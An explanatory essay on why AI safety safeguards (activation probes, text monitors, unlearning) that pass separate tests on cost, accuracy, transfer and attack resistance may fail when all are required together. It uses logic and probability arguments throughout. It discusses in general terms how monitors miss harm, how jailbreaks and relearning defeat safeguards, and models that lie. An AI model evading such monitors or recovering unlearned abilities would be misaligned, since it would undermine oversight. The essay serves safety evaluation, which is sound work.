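# Why AI safety techniques that pass separate tests often fail when all the properties are required at once

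## Probes, monitors, unlearning and the properties claimed for them

AI safety techniques are methods for preventing, detecting or limiting harmful behaviour by AI systems. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, they include probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal state), text monitors (separate systems that read what the user and the model write) and unlearning (procedures that alter a trained model to remove some knowledge or ability). A deployed technique has to meet several requirements at once. It must catch or remove the right things at an affordable price, keep doing so on inputs that nobody anticipated, and often withstand people trying to defeat it. Researchers tend to measure these properties one at a time, often on different versions of the technique.

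### Activations and linear probes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a series of layers then updates one after another, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. The model uses the last layer's output to compute which token is likely to come next. The intermediate lists are called activations, or "hidden states" in some papers. They change with every input, but the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how each layer updates the lists, stay fixed while the model is in use.

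Activations often carry information about what a text means as well as how it is worded. If harmful and harmless requests leave different patterns in them, a very simple classifier may be enough to tell the two apart. The standard choice is a linear probe, which Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, write in a single line. Average the activations at one layer over all the tokens of a prompt, which gives one list of numbers z. Multiply each number by a weight of its own, add up the products, and add a constant called the bias:

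s = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_D z_D

Here D is the model's width, meaning the length of the list. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), then converts s into a score between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, and the probe flags any prompt that scores above it.

Suppose a toy model has a width of three and activations of 0.5, −1 and 2, and a probe reads them with weights of 2, 1 and 0.5 and a bias of −0.5. The weighted sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, the bias brings it to 0.5, and the sigmoid gives a score of about 0.62. The probe raises a flag at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.9, even though the prompt and the probe's weights are the same.

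In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the usual way to train a probe. Developers run labelled prompts through the language model, save the activations at a layer near the middle, and adjust the probe's weights and bias until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. This does not change the language model.

Two classifiers that are both called probes may have little in common beyond the general idea. A developer can read one layer or many, and can combine the tokens by averaging them, taking the highest-scoring one, using only the last one, or learning how much weight to give each. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compares six such methods. A probe can also produce a new score at every token, which lets the operator stop a response partway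 through.

### Text monitors

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor as "a second system that reads the interaction and flags anything harmful". A text monitor reads only the written conversation and is usually a language model itself.

There are two common ways to build a monitor. The quicker way is to prompt an existing model with the conversation and instructions for judging it. To get a score rather than a yes or no, McKenzie and colleagues supply two ready-made verdicts and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to them, while Pramod and colleagues ask for a suspicion rating from 1 to 10 and average several answers. The slower way is to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on labelled conversations. McKenzie and colleagues first replace the part of the model that predicts the next token with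 one that outputs a classification. With either method, if the monitor produces a score, the operator has to choose a threshold.

Text monitors also differ in how much of the conversation they see and how often they check it. One might read only the user's prompt. Another might read each response once it is complete, which is too late if an AI agent has already emailed someone's passwords to an attacker. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and other Anthropic researchers, describes an exchange classifier that first reads the prompt and then follows the response in batches of tokens as the model generates it, judging each batch in the context of everything before it. Developers can also chain monitors into a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only some cases to one that uses more.

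### Unlearning

Unlearning changes the protected model's weights, whereas probes and monitors leave the model as it is. Unlearning divides the training data into a forget set, the text whose influence should disappear, and a retain set, the rest of the data, on which performance should stay the same. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal as a model that behaves as though it had never encountered the forget set. Retraining from scratch on the retain set alone would achieve this exactly, but it costs far too much for a large model, so practical methods approximate the result by editing the finished model.

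The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts each weight in the direction that makes the training text more probable, and gradient ascent makes the opposite adjustments for text in the forget set. It has no built-in stopping point, and the weights it changes also serve other purposes. Negative preference optimization weakens the updates as the edited model's probability for the forget text falls far below the original model's. Many methods also include ordinary training on retain-set text to preserve the model's other abilities.

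Lee and colleagues focused on copyright and privacy, and their forget sets consist of news articles and the Harry Potter books. In safety work, the target is more often a dangerous ability, such as knowing how to make a pathogen more transmissible. The forget set is then a sample of writing on the subject, and researchers hope that unlearning the sample will remove the whole ability.

### Accuracy, and what AUROC leaves out

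The false-positive rate of a monitor or probe is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses. Papers often report the share of harmful cases it catches, called the true-positive rate or recall. Raising the threshold for flagging generally lowers the false-positive rate but increases the false-negative rate, so either rate means little without the other.

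Harm is rare in real traffic, so even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor catches 90 of those at a false-positive rate of 1%. It will also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations. At five minutes per alarm, reviewers would spend roughly 840 hours a day reading, nearly all of it on harmless conversations. Pramod and colleagues therefore treat false positives as a fixed budget and tie the threshold to human review capacity.

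Many papers instead report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, as *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) defines it for a probe meant to detect mistaken tool calls. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC is useful for comparing classifiers because it requires no threshold and does not depend on how common the harmful cases are.

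Those same advantages make AUROC a poor guide to how a deployed monitor will perform. Two detectors could each have an AUROC of 0.95. The first scores 95% of harmful cases above every harmless case and the remaining 5% below every harmless case. The second gives every harmful case the same score, which is above 95% of harmless cases and below the other 5%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the first catches 95% of harmful cases, while the second catches none because more than 1% of harmless cases score above every harmful one. For this reason, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, recommend AUROC only as a complement to detection rates at a stated, low false-positive rate.

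A stated false-positive rate may not hold for real traffic. To set a threshold, a developer typically scores a batch of harmless prompts and places the cut-off where only the permitted share exceeds it. With 1,000 prompts and a permitted share of 1%, ten will score above the cut-off, but that 1% describes only those prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues distinguish this target from the realized false-positive rate, which is measured on a separate set of harmless traffic. The two can differ whenever real users write differently from the people who composed the calibration prompts.

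Unlearning can also fail by removing too little or too much. The usual test consists of questions about the forget set, on which the model should now do badly, and about the retain set, on which it should do as well as before. Lee and colleagues list six requirements. The edited model should not reproduce the removed text word for word, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. The model should also remain useful for other tasks, and the method should work for large forget sets and for successive removal requests.

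### Cost

The most common measure of a safeguard's burden is overhead, the extra computation it adds to running the model. Probes add very little, as Cunningham and colleagues show with a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with about 27 billion parameters (weights). Each number the probe reads requires one multiplication and one addition. The paper gives the model 46 layers and a width of 4,096, so the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377 thousand, operations per token. The alternative is a separate text classifier built on the smaller Gemma 3 4B. A language model uses roughly two operations per parameter to process a token, so the classifier needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many as the probe.

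The dimensions in that calculation appear to be wrong. A copy of the model's configuration file on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, lists 62 layers and a width of 5,376, which raises the probe's computation to about 667 thousand operations. The calculation also uses a round figure for the classifier. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 3.2 billion parameters for the smaller model and 25.6 billion for the larger, excluding embeddings (the table that turns tokens into their first lists of numbers). With these numbers, the protected model uses about 51 billion operations per token. The separate classifier adds 6.4 billion, or around 12.5%, and the probe adds about a thousandth of one percent. The gap between the classifier and the probe shrinks to a factor of just under 10,000, which hardly affects the conclusion.

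A probe's computational overhead depends on the serving set-up as well as on the probe itself. The overhead is low when the probe reads activations that the protected model has already computed while answering. If an operator has only the text of a conversation, they must replay it through a model to obtain the activations. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) point out in *When Do Model Internals Help?* that this takes a full additional pass.

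Monitoring takes time and labour as well as computation. A text monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every message processes 210 messages' worth of text over 20 messages of equal length, unless it stores its earlier work. Users notice a delay if a response has to wait for the monitor's verdict. Labelled training data takes effort to collect, though developers increasingly have other language models write and label it. Every alarm that goes to a person also takes staff time, which can easily cost more than the computation that produced the alarm.

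### Transfer and resistance to attack

Transfer means maintaining performance under conditions that differ from training. The usual measure is accuracy on the unfamiliar cases, ideally with the original threshold unchanged.

Deployment may differ from training in the data, as when a developer trains a probe on short synthetic prompts and users then paste in entire codebases. It may also differ in the behaviour to be detected, as when a detector trained on requests about cybercrime is applied to requests about physical violence. The protected model may change too. A probe's weights refer to particular positions in one model's activations, and in another model those positions mean something else, if they exist at all. Moving a probe to a new model therefore generally means training a new one by the same recipe. An operator can use the same text monitor on a new model, although its accuracy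 may shift if the new model writes differently.

Attackers make this problem harder because they look for the inputs on which a safeguard fails. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak, and the standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain harmful output. This rate depends heavily on who is attacking. A fixed collection of old jailbreaks is convenient and repeatable, but it contains no attack designed for the safeguard under test. Red-teaming, in which people try to break the system and adjust as they go, is more demanding and much more expensive. Cunningham and colleagues give their red-teamers eight forbidden questions and count a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack obtains sufficiently detailed answers to more than five. They then divide the number of these vulnerabilities by the number of queries submitted. With unlearning,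 the attacker may have the model's weights and can train it further to recover the removed knowledge, which researchers call relearning.

There is plenty of evidence on all these properties, but it is scattered. Guan and colleagues note that studies often evaluate probes and text monitors with different models, datasets and protocols. Similarly, Tehabsim and colleagues write that jailbreak detectors' calibration, training data and detection rates at low false-positive rates are "not jointly characterized in current evaluations".

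Suppose one paper shows that a probe adds almost no computation, another that a probe separates harmful from harmless requests, a third that a probe keeps working on unfamiliar data, and a fourth that a system containing a probe holds up under red-teaming. An operator will install a single configuration, with one set of weights and one threshold, attached to one model in one serving set-up, and needs that configuration to have all four properties together. The four findings can all be correct without establishing this joint claim, because each may come from a different configuration.

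## What a joint claim says, and why separate results do not establish it

### One configuration, or one for each property

A joint claim is the claim that a single configuration has every required property under specified conditions of use. Each property has a number attached, and the conditions include details such as the traffic a service receives and the attackers it faces.

Separate papers usually support a weaker statement, that for every property on the list there is some configuration with that property. The difference is clearest in logical notation, where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Let H(c, p) mean that configuration c has property p under the conditions of use.

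Joint claim: ∃c ∀p H(c, p)

Separate results: ∀p ∃c H(c, p)

To defend the joint claim, a developer has to name one configuration and show that it has every property, whereas the weaker statement allows a different configuration for each property. Inferring the joint claim from the weaker statement is a fallacy called a quantifier shift, because it swaps the order of the quantifiers ∃ and ∀. Inferring "one woman is everyone's mother" from "everyone has a mother" is the same mistake. The joint claim does imply the weaker statement, since a configuration with every property can serve as the example for each of them.

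Suppose an operator wants a safeguard that adds no more than 1% to the computation, catches at least 90% of harmful conversations like those in its training data, and catches at least 80% of harmful conversations from an unfamiliar source, all at a false-positive rate of 1%. These invented figures describe three candidates:

| Configuration | Overhead | Caught, familiar data | Caught, unfamiliar data | Requirement missed |
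|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small probe | 0.001% | 82% | 81% | Accuracy on familiar data |
| Large probe | 0.01% | 94% | 63% | Transfer |
| Text monitor | 12% | 93% | 88% | Cost |

Two candidates meet each requirement, and for any two requirements some candidate meets both, but none meets all three. A study that measures two properties together on one configuration is better evidence than two studies of one property each, but it cannot replace a test of the third.

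Readers of published research rarely see the whole table. One paper might report only the small probe's overhead, another only the large probe's accuracy on familiar data, and a third only the text monitor's accuracy on unfamiliar data. All three results are passes, but the other six cells are blank. There are 64 ways to fill them with passes and failures. In 37 of them at least one configuration passes everything, and in the other 27 none does. These counts are not probabilities, because the 64 patterns need not be equally likely. But they show that the three results don't establish either that some configuration passes everything or that none does.

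The same mistake can happen with test conditions. Two papers might test an identical configuration, one on short chat messages and the other on long documents, and a reader might then assume that both results hold for both kinds of input. Even within one paper, if researchers train a probe at each of 40 layers and report the best layer for each dataset, the high scores may come from several probes, none of which did well on every dataset. Similarly, an AUROC summarizes performance across many thresholds, each of which makes a different configuration, and the operator still has to pick one.

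A joint claim is much harder to disprove than to prove, because a single example proves it, while disproving it requires ruling out every configuration that anyone could build. All three candidates in the table fail, but a fourth could still succeed. That possibility is little help to an operator who has to install a system soon.

### What separate rates imply about a joint rate

So far each property has either held or failed, but in practice a safeguard may be affordable for some users and too expensive for others. Suppose a vendor sells one configuration to 100 companies, and it is affordable for 90 of them, accurate enough for 90, and good enough on unfamiliar inputs for 90. The number of companies that get all three properties depends on how the failures overlap. If all three failures affect the same ten companies, the other 90 get all three properties. If each failure affects a different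 ten companies, only 70 do.

The general rule has the same two limits. If n properties hold in shares p₁ to pₙ of deployments, the share in which all of them hold together satisfies

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ joint share ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

The properties cannot all hold together more often than the rarest of them holds, which gives the upper limit. For the lower limit, property 1 fails in a share 1 − p₁ of deployments, property 2 in a share 1 − p₂, and so on. In the worst case, no two of these failures occur in the same deployment, so the share of deployments with some failure is the sum of these shares, n − (p₁ + … + pₙ). Subtracting that sum from 1 gives the formula for the lower limit, which includes a maximum with 0 because a share cannot be negative. Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet inequalities.

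*The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington, 1995) illustrates them with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. Their combined length is 1.7, so if both lie lengthwise in the box, they must overlap by at least 0.7. They cannot overlap by more than 0.8, the length of the shorter match.

Many people would instead multiply the shares, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 for the vendor's three properties. Multiplication is correct if the properties are independent, meaning that a failure of one does not change the chance that another fails. The table shows how the three figures change as requirements are added.

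| Number of properties, each holding in 90% of deployments | Lowest possible joint share | Joint share if independent | Highest possible joint share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 3 | 70% | 72.9% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 59.0% | 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 34.9% | 90% |

If three properties each hold in 90% of deployments, all three hold together in 90% only in the best case, in which all the failures fall on the same deployments. With only a few properties, if the failures are independent, the joint share is much closer to the worst case, in which none overlap, because rare failures seldom coincide by chance. To guarantee a joint share of 90% however the failures overlap, a developer needs each of three properties to hold in about 96.7% of deployments, or each of five to hold in 98%.

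Real failures may overlap more than chance would predict. A company whose users paste in entire books may find the same monitor slow, expensive and inaccurate. Failures may also overlap less. Longer conversations cost far more to monitor but give the monitor more text to judge, so the monitor may be too expensive for companies with long conversations and inaccurate for those with very short ones.

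This arithmetic assumes that all the shares describe the same configuration in the same set of deployments. If the three figures of 90% come from three different configurations, they imply almost nothing about how often any one configuration has all three properties. The configuration that was affordable in 90% of deployments could have all three in anywhere from 0 to 90% of them, because nobody has measured how often it is accurate or copes with unfamiliar inputs.

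### How uncertainty adds up

The same limits apply to how confident a reader can be in a joint claim, given their confidence in each step of the argument for it. *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (Adams and Levine, 1975) defines the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false. It begins from the theorem that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises.

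Edgington credits Adams with first recognizing the importance of this result, and proves it in a few steps. The conclusion of a valid argument from one premise is at least as probable as that premise. An argument with many premises becomes an argument with one if we join them all with "and". When we join two statements, the uncertainty of the combined statement is at most the sum of their uncertainties, as in the matchbox example, and repeating the step covers any number of statements.

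The theorem applies only to valid arguments, as a pair of Edgington's examples shows. Someone who is 90% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John, and 80% sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue, must be at least 70% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But someone can be 90% sure that Mary will beat John at tennis and 80% sure that John will beat Sue, and still think that Mary has no chance against Sue, because it is possible for Mary to beat John, John to beat Sue, and Sue to beat Mary. The tennis argument is invalid, so confidence in its premises does not limit how much someone can doubt its conclusion. An argument that rests on a quantifier shift is also invalid, so a reader could be certain of the results of four papers on four configurations and still doubt that any one configuration has all four properties.

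Adding the missing premises can make the argument valid, but each one brings its own uncertainty. How much this adds to the conclusion's uncertainty depends on whether the premises are essential, meaning that the conclusion doesn't follow without any one of them. Adams and Levine show that if all the premises are essential, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as large as the sum of the premises' uncertainties, up to a maximum of 1. With twenty essential premises that are each 95% probable, the conclusion's probability can therefore be as low as zero, since 20 × 0.05 = 1.

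People do draw sensible conclusions from far more than twenty uncertain premises, and Adams and Levine explain this by redundancy. In their example, 629 of the 1,000 people in a telephone survey say they are Democrats. It would be rash to conclude that exactly 629 are Democrats, because that depends on every answer, but it seems reasonable to conclude that at least 600 are, because no single answer is essential to that conclusion. If each answer has, say, a 1% chance of being wrong, the expected number of false answers among the 629 is 6.29. The "at least 600" conclusion fails only if at least 30 of them are false. The probability of that is at most 6.29/30, or about 21%, however the errors are related, because a higher probability would push the expected number above 6.29. The conclusion is therefore at least 79% probable. For the exact figure, the uncertainties of all 1,000 answers add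 up to 10, which is too high to guarantee any minimum probability.

Redundant studies do little to protect a joint claim, because they strengthen the evidence for one property at a time and the operator requires every property on the list. Five studies of a probe's accuracy can make up for a mistake in one of them, but they cannot replace a missing study of how the probe handles unfamiliar data.

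Assuming independence would give a more reassuring answer for long arguments. Adams and Levine don't, because they regard independence as an inductive assumption, which needs evidence from the world and isn't supplied by logic. They call an inference "deceptively deductive" when its conclusion follows validly from the premises but is probable only if independence is assumed. Multiplying success rates from separate papers relies on such an assumption, which usually nobody has tested.

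Success rates can be validly multiplied when each one covers only the deployments that passed the earlier tests. Adams and Levine note that when premises are conditional, products of probabilities can sometimes replace sums of uncertainties as the limit. Suppose a configuration is affordable in 90% of deployments, accurate in 90% of the affordable ones, and good on unfamiliar data in 90% of those that are both affordable and accurate. It then has all three properties in exactly 72.9% of deployments, whether or not the properties are independent. But researchers can get these figures only by checking several properties in the same deployments.

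### Lotteries and prefaces

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether believing each part of a conjunction makes it rational to believe the whole. The classic problem is the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg presented in 1961. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so it seems rational to accept, for each ticket, that it will lose. If it is also rational to combine accepted statements, then it is rational to accept that every ticket will lose, which contradicts the fact that one will win.

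Three plausible principles together produce the contradiction: it is rational to accept what is very probable, it is irrational to accept what one knows to be inconsistent, and if it is rational to accept each of two statements, it is rational to accept both together. Kyburg rejected the third, so on his view a person can rationally accept each statement about a ticket without accepting their conjunction.

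The lottery is also the worst case of the uncertainty sum. Each of the 1,000 statements "this ticket will lose" has an uncertainty of 0.001, so the uncertainties add up to exactly 1. Only one ticket can win, so no two of the statements can be false together, and the uncertainty of the joint claim equals the full sum. The unlucky vendor's failures did not overlap either, because each of the three kinds struck a separate group of companies.

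In David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, an author has checked every statement in a book and believes each one. The author also believes that at least one of them is false, because even careful books nearly always contain mistakes, and apologizes in the preface for any that remain. If the book makes 300 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 5%.

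Edgington argues that the trouble comes from treating belief as yes or no. Someone who does this, while allowing that belief can fall short of certainty, cannot explain why joining two beliefs is usually harmless but joining a thousand is disastrous. If beliefs come in degrees, each conjunction can add a little uncertainty and a long series can add a great deal, so it is sensible to keep track of the total.

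The lottery paradox involves far more premises than a joint claim about four properties. If four premises were each 99% probable and together entailed the joint claim, the claim would be at least 96% probable. The preface paradox is a closer parallel, because the author has evidence about the book as a whole that does not come from checking its sentences. Similarly, a developer may have good test results for every property of a safeguard and know that earlier safeguards with equally good results failed in use. It would be a mistake to ignore that record just because no single test result has been shown wrong.

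### Whether scientists may join separate theories

Science depends on combining separate findings, so refusing ever to do so would also be a mistake. This practice became important in the debate over scientific realism. Realists hold that accepting a scientific theory means believing it is at least approximately true, including its claims about things nobody can observe directly, such as electrons. Their opponents think acceptance commits a scientist to less. Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism requires only the belief that a theory is empirically adequate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains that this means roughly that the theory's claims about observable things and events are true.

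Hilary Putnam and Richard Boyd were among the realists who raised the conjunction objection. Scientists who accept two theories routinely combine them and rely on what follows. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism*, this is justified if both theories are true, because the combination is then true as well. It is not justified merely because each theory makes only correct predictions, since their claims about unobservable things may still contradict each other, and every prediction, including false ones, follows from a contradiction.

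The theories can be consistent and still make a false prediction together. Suppose one theory is that every sealed box contains an undetectable fluid, and another is that any box containing this fluid glows when heated. Neither makes a testable prediction alone, because the first involves no observable effect and the second gives no way to tell which boxes contain the fluid. Both are therefore observationally correct. Together, they predict that every sealed box glows when heated, which is false.

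*What Is "Realism"?* (Putnam, 1975) presents a wider argument by Boyd for believing that theories are true. The argument uses two principles: the terms of a mature science typically refer to real things, and its laws are typically approximately true. Scientists act on these principles when they look for new theories that preserve the old laws as special cases, and their success is some evidence for the principles. Putnam adds that replacing "true" with something like "simple and leads to true predictions" would ruin the explanation.

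The words "typically" and "approximately" limit how far a realist can take this. Even if most laws are true, a conjunction of very many laws may be false, as in the preface paradox. Errors in approximations can also compound. The product of two figures that are each 1% too high is about 2% too high. Boyd (1983) describes the progress of mature sciences as largely a series of increasingly accurate approximations to the truth, which is a reason for confidence in combinations of a few good theories, but not in combinations of unlimited size.

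Van Fraassen (1980), in *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, a chapter of his book *The Scientific Image*, replies that the objection gets scientific practice wrong. Scientists rarely just join two accepted theories with an "and". In his view, unifying theories mainly means correcting them. One of his examples is an astronaut moving on the Moon. Physiologists who study posture on Earth already account for gravity's pull on muscles. To explain how someone walks on the Moon in a spacesuit, they need a theory that covers both the living body and the lifeless suit, in weaker gravity than their usual models assume. They adjust the theories until they fit together, and then have to check whether the result agrees with observation.

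Trout (1992), in *Theory-conjunction and mercenary reliance*, replies on behalf of realists that van Fraassen's account misses the "mercenary" way scientists rely on one another's theories. On Trout's view, only a realist can consistently make sense of this reliance. This has some merit as a description of how scientists work. A biologist who uses an electron microscope does not first revise the physics of electrons, and science would be much slower if scientists had to re-examine every theory they borrowed.

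For safeguards, we don't need to settle which side is right about unobservable things, because anyone with access can measure a safeguard's compute use and error rates. The logical form of the findings does matter. If "some probe uses little compute" and "some probe is accurate" are both true, then their conjunction is also true. But it doesn't follow that one probe has both properties, and a reader makes an error by assuming that "some probe" refers to the same probe each time.

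The stronger conclusion is justified when we have good reason to think that all members of a class are alike in the relevant respects. Physicists can measure the charge of some electrons and the mass of others, and conclude that every electron has both that charge and that mass. They have excellent grounds for thinking that all electrons are alike in these respects, so each measurement supports a statement about every electron, and the two statements can be combined. Probes vary far more than electrons do, so we may learn very little about one probe by measuring another.

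### The premises behind an inference from separate papers

An argument from separate papers to a joint claim therefore needs several premises that papers and their readers tend to leave unstated:

1. Each paper's measurement is correct for the configuration and conditions that the researchers tested.
2. The papers tested the same configuration, apart from settings that the operator can adjust.
3. The conditions of each test match the conditions of use.
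4. No adjustable setting improves one required property while making another worse.

The argument is only useful if the total uncertainty of these premises is also small enough for the decision at hand.

In most papers, researchers put nearly all their effort into making their measurements correct. They use larger datasets, repeat runs and report margins of error. This is worthwhile, but it doesn't support the other premises. For example, measuring one probe more precisely doesn't show that the result holds for anything other than that probe.

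The premise that separate results describe the same configuration is false more often than it appears, because researchers use one name for many versions of a technique. For example, a developer who adds training examples to improve a probe's performance on legal documents gets new probe weights, which may do worse on computer code even if the language model is unchanged. The earlier results then describe a configuration that the operator no longer has. They may still be a good guide to the new one, but someone has to explain why.

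Test conditions can differ even when the configuration stays the same. A team may measure delay with one user at a time, although the service will handle thousands. It may measure the false-positive rate on everyday chat and the detection rate on a collection of cyberattack requests. But the service might be a coding assistant, where innocent requests look far more like attacks than everyday chat does. Each number is accurate for its own test, but together they don't show how the service will perform in use.

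Two tests of the same probe may not establish a joint claim if they used different settings. The difference does not matter if a setting affects only one property, or if moving it in one direction improves every property, because the operator can choose the better value and lose nothing. But a setting may improve one property and worsen another. For example, one trial might show that a high dose of a drug cures a disease, and another that a low dose is safe, yet there may be no dose that is both safe and effective.

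A detection threshold works in the same way. In an invented example, an operator wants a monitor that catches at least 90% of harmful conversations and flags at most 1% of harmless ones. One team sets the threshold at 0.6 and reports that the monitor catches 95% of harmful conversations. Another team sets it at 0.9 and reports that the monitor flags only 0.5% of harmless ones. Each result meets one requirement, but a threshold that meets both may not exist. If the monitor catches 88% and flags 1.2% at a threshold of 0.8, then no threshold meets both requirements, because a higher one cannot catch more than 88% and a lower one cannot flag less than 1.2%. The reasons such conflicts arise in actual safeguards differ from one technique to another.

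Some made-up but plausible numbers show how the uncertainties combine. An operator considers four properties and is 97% sure that each paper's measurement is correct. The papers used somewhat different versions of the technique, so the operator is only 80% sure that the results carry over to the version on offer. The operator is also 80% sure that the test conditions are close enough to the real ones, and 90% sure that no setting puts two of the properties in conflict. The uncertainties add up to 4 × 0.03 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.62, so these premises guarantee only that the joint claim is at least 38% likely. If the premises are independent, the probability that all of them are true is about 51%.

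The joint claim may be more probable than either figure, since a configuration can have all four properties even if one of the premises is false. But the operator needs a further reason to believe it is more probable. Even if all four original measurements were beyond doubt, the guarantee would rise only from 38% to 50%. Testing the four properties on the version on offer, in the conditions of use, makes the other three premises unnecessary. If the new measurements are as reliable as the old ones, only the 12% uncertainty about measurement remains, and the guarantee becomes 88%.

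### When dividing the work is enough

The most serious objection to demanding joint evidence is that studying different properties in separate papers is a normal and efficient way to do science. A group with expertise in attacks can study robustness while another works on computing requirements. Changing one thing at a time also makes it easier to learn why a technique works. If every paper on probes had to include red-teaming, measure computing requirements and test several language models, few small teams could publish, and many useful ideas would be delayed or lost.

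This is largely right as an account of how to do research. Early on, researchers want to know whether a property is attainable at all, and one configuration that has it is enough to show that. Separate tests are also a good way to eliminate candidates, because a configuration that fails one requirement under the conditions of use cannot satisfy the joint claim. With 20 candidates and five requirements, a developer can calculate every candidate's cost first, discard those that are too expensive, and have red-teamers test only the few that remain. This takes much less work than running all 100 tests, and it still ends with some candidates that have passed everything.

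Separate evidence can establish part of a joint claim if at least one finding covers a whole class of configurations. For example, the number of operations a linear probe performs does not depend on the values of its weights, so one calculation applies to every linear probe of the same size on a given language model. If another paper finds that a particular probe of that size is accurate, a reader can conclude without further measurement that this probe is accurate and needs little compute, as long as the operator already has the activations.

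A wide margin also helps. If an operator allows an overhead of 1%, a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B could need a hundred times as many operations as calculated and still be well within the limit, so small differences between versions do not matter. But if a probe catches 91% of harmful cases and the requirement is 90%, retraining it could easily turn a pass into a failure.

Accuracy, transfer and resistance to attack seldom allow either shortcut. They depend on the particular weights, training data and inputs, so they can't be calculated from a probe's size. Results on many similar configurations may justify a general expectation, as experience with many electrons does, but only if those results are consistent across the range of versions and conditions that the operator might use. One success on one model is far from enough to show that consistency.

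The objection is wrong about decisions to deploy. A biologist can use an electron microscope without redoing the physics because many people have already used the whole instrument successfully. A new safeguard assembled from separate findings has no such history. The claim that the combination works is a new hypothesis, much like van Fraassen's theory of the astronaut and the spacesuit, and whoever recommends deploying the safeguard needs to test it as a whole. The researchers who each measured one property can reasonably leave that test to someone else, as long as they don't describe their results as if it had already been done.

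## Why properties that hold separately come apart

A safeguard that does well on separate tests can fail a joint test for five reasons. Some conflicts disappear once someone checks which version each paper tested, but engineering cannot remove others. A developer who knows the reason can tell whether to build something new, repeat a measurement or change the requirements.

### One name for several configurations

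Two results reported for the same technique may come from different versions of it. Suppose a company reads that "the deception probe" catches 95% of lies, and reads elsewhere that researchers used "the deception probe" to halve a model's rate of lying. It installs a probe and expects both benefits, but the first result came from reading layer 12 and the second from altering layer 20 with different weights. The company can check for this problem by listing the weights, layer, threshold, training data and protected model behind each result. If the lists differ, it can choose one configuration and repeat the missing measurements on it.

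Research on probes offers many real cases. A probe has one weight for each activation, so researchers can treat its weights as a direction in the space of possible activations. They detect a behaviour by measuring how far the activations lie along that direction. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes. A direction that is good for detection may not be good for steering. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, selects layers separately for detection and steering.

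In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction that detects a property can also control the model's behaviour. They asked a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, about real places and invented ones such as "Norlandia". A linear probe distinguished the two perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But a direction that detected invented names lay about 83° from the one that made the model decline to answer, close to the roughly 90° expected of unrelated directions. When the researchers steered with a second detecting direction, the difference between the average activations for invented and real names, the model fabricated more. For a simpler behaviour, whether the model wraps its output in formatting marks, one direction worked for both detection and control. The angle alone does not predict which behaviours a developer can steer, because the two directions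 that detected invented names also lay about 83° from each other.

Other studies report similar results. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering along probes' directions corrected none of the models' hallucinations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks activations into components and measures how often removing them changes the model's true-or-false answers. Removing components that only the probe relied on changed 6% of answers, compared with 13–27% for components that both the probe and the model relied on, and 1% for random ones.

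Removal experiments can also mislead, because a model may still use information even if deleting the direction a probe reads has no effect. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a layer that stores the same yes-or-no fact twice, as two identical numbers. Deleting the number a probe reads disables that probe, but a retrained probe can read the other number, and so can the rest of the model. In Jiang's experiments on small models, retrained probes recovered their original accuracy in every case tested. Jiang then deleted one direction after another until no linear probe could beat chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task, but less than 3% when the same number of random directions was deleted. Suppressing a behaviour may therefore require deleting many more directions than a probe needs to detect it.

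### A setting that helps one property and harms another

A hypothetical unlearning method has an adjustable strength. At low strength, the edited model answers 60% of questions about the forbidden subject correctly and keeps 98% of its other abilities. At medium strength the figures are 40% and 93%, and at high strength 26% and 81%. An operator who wants the model to answer at most 30% of the forbidden questions correctly and keep at least 90% of its other abilities might find the 26% in one paper and the 98% in another, although no strength achieves both. Testing the method properly means varying the strength across its whole range, measuring every property at each value, and checking whether any value meets all the requirements. If none does, this method can't meet them together, but another method might.

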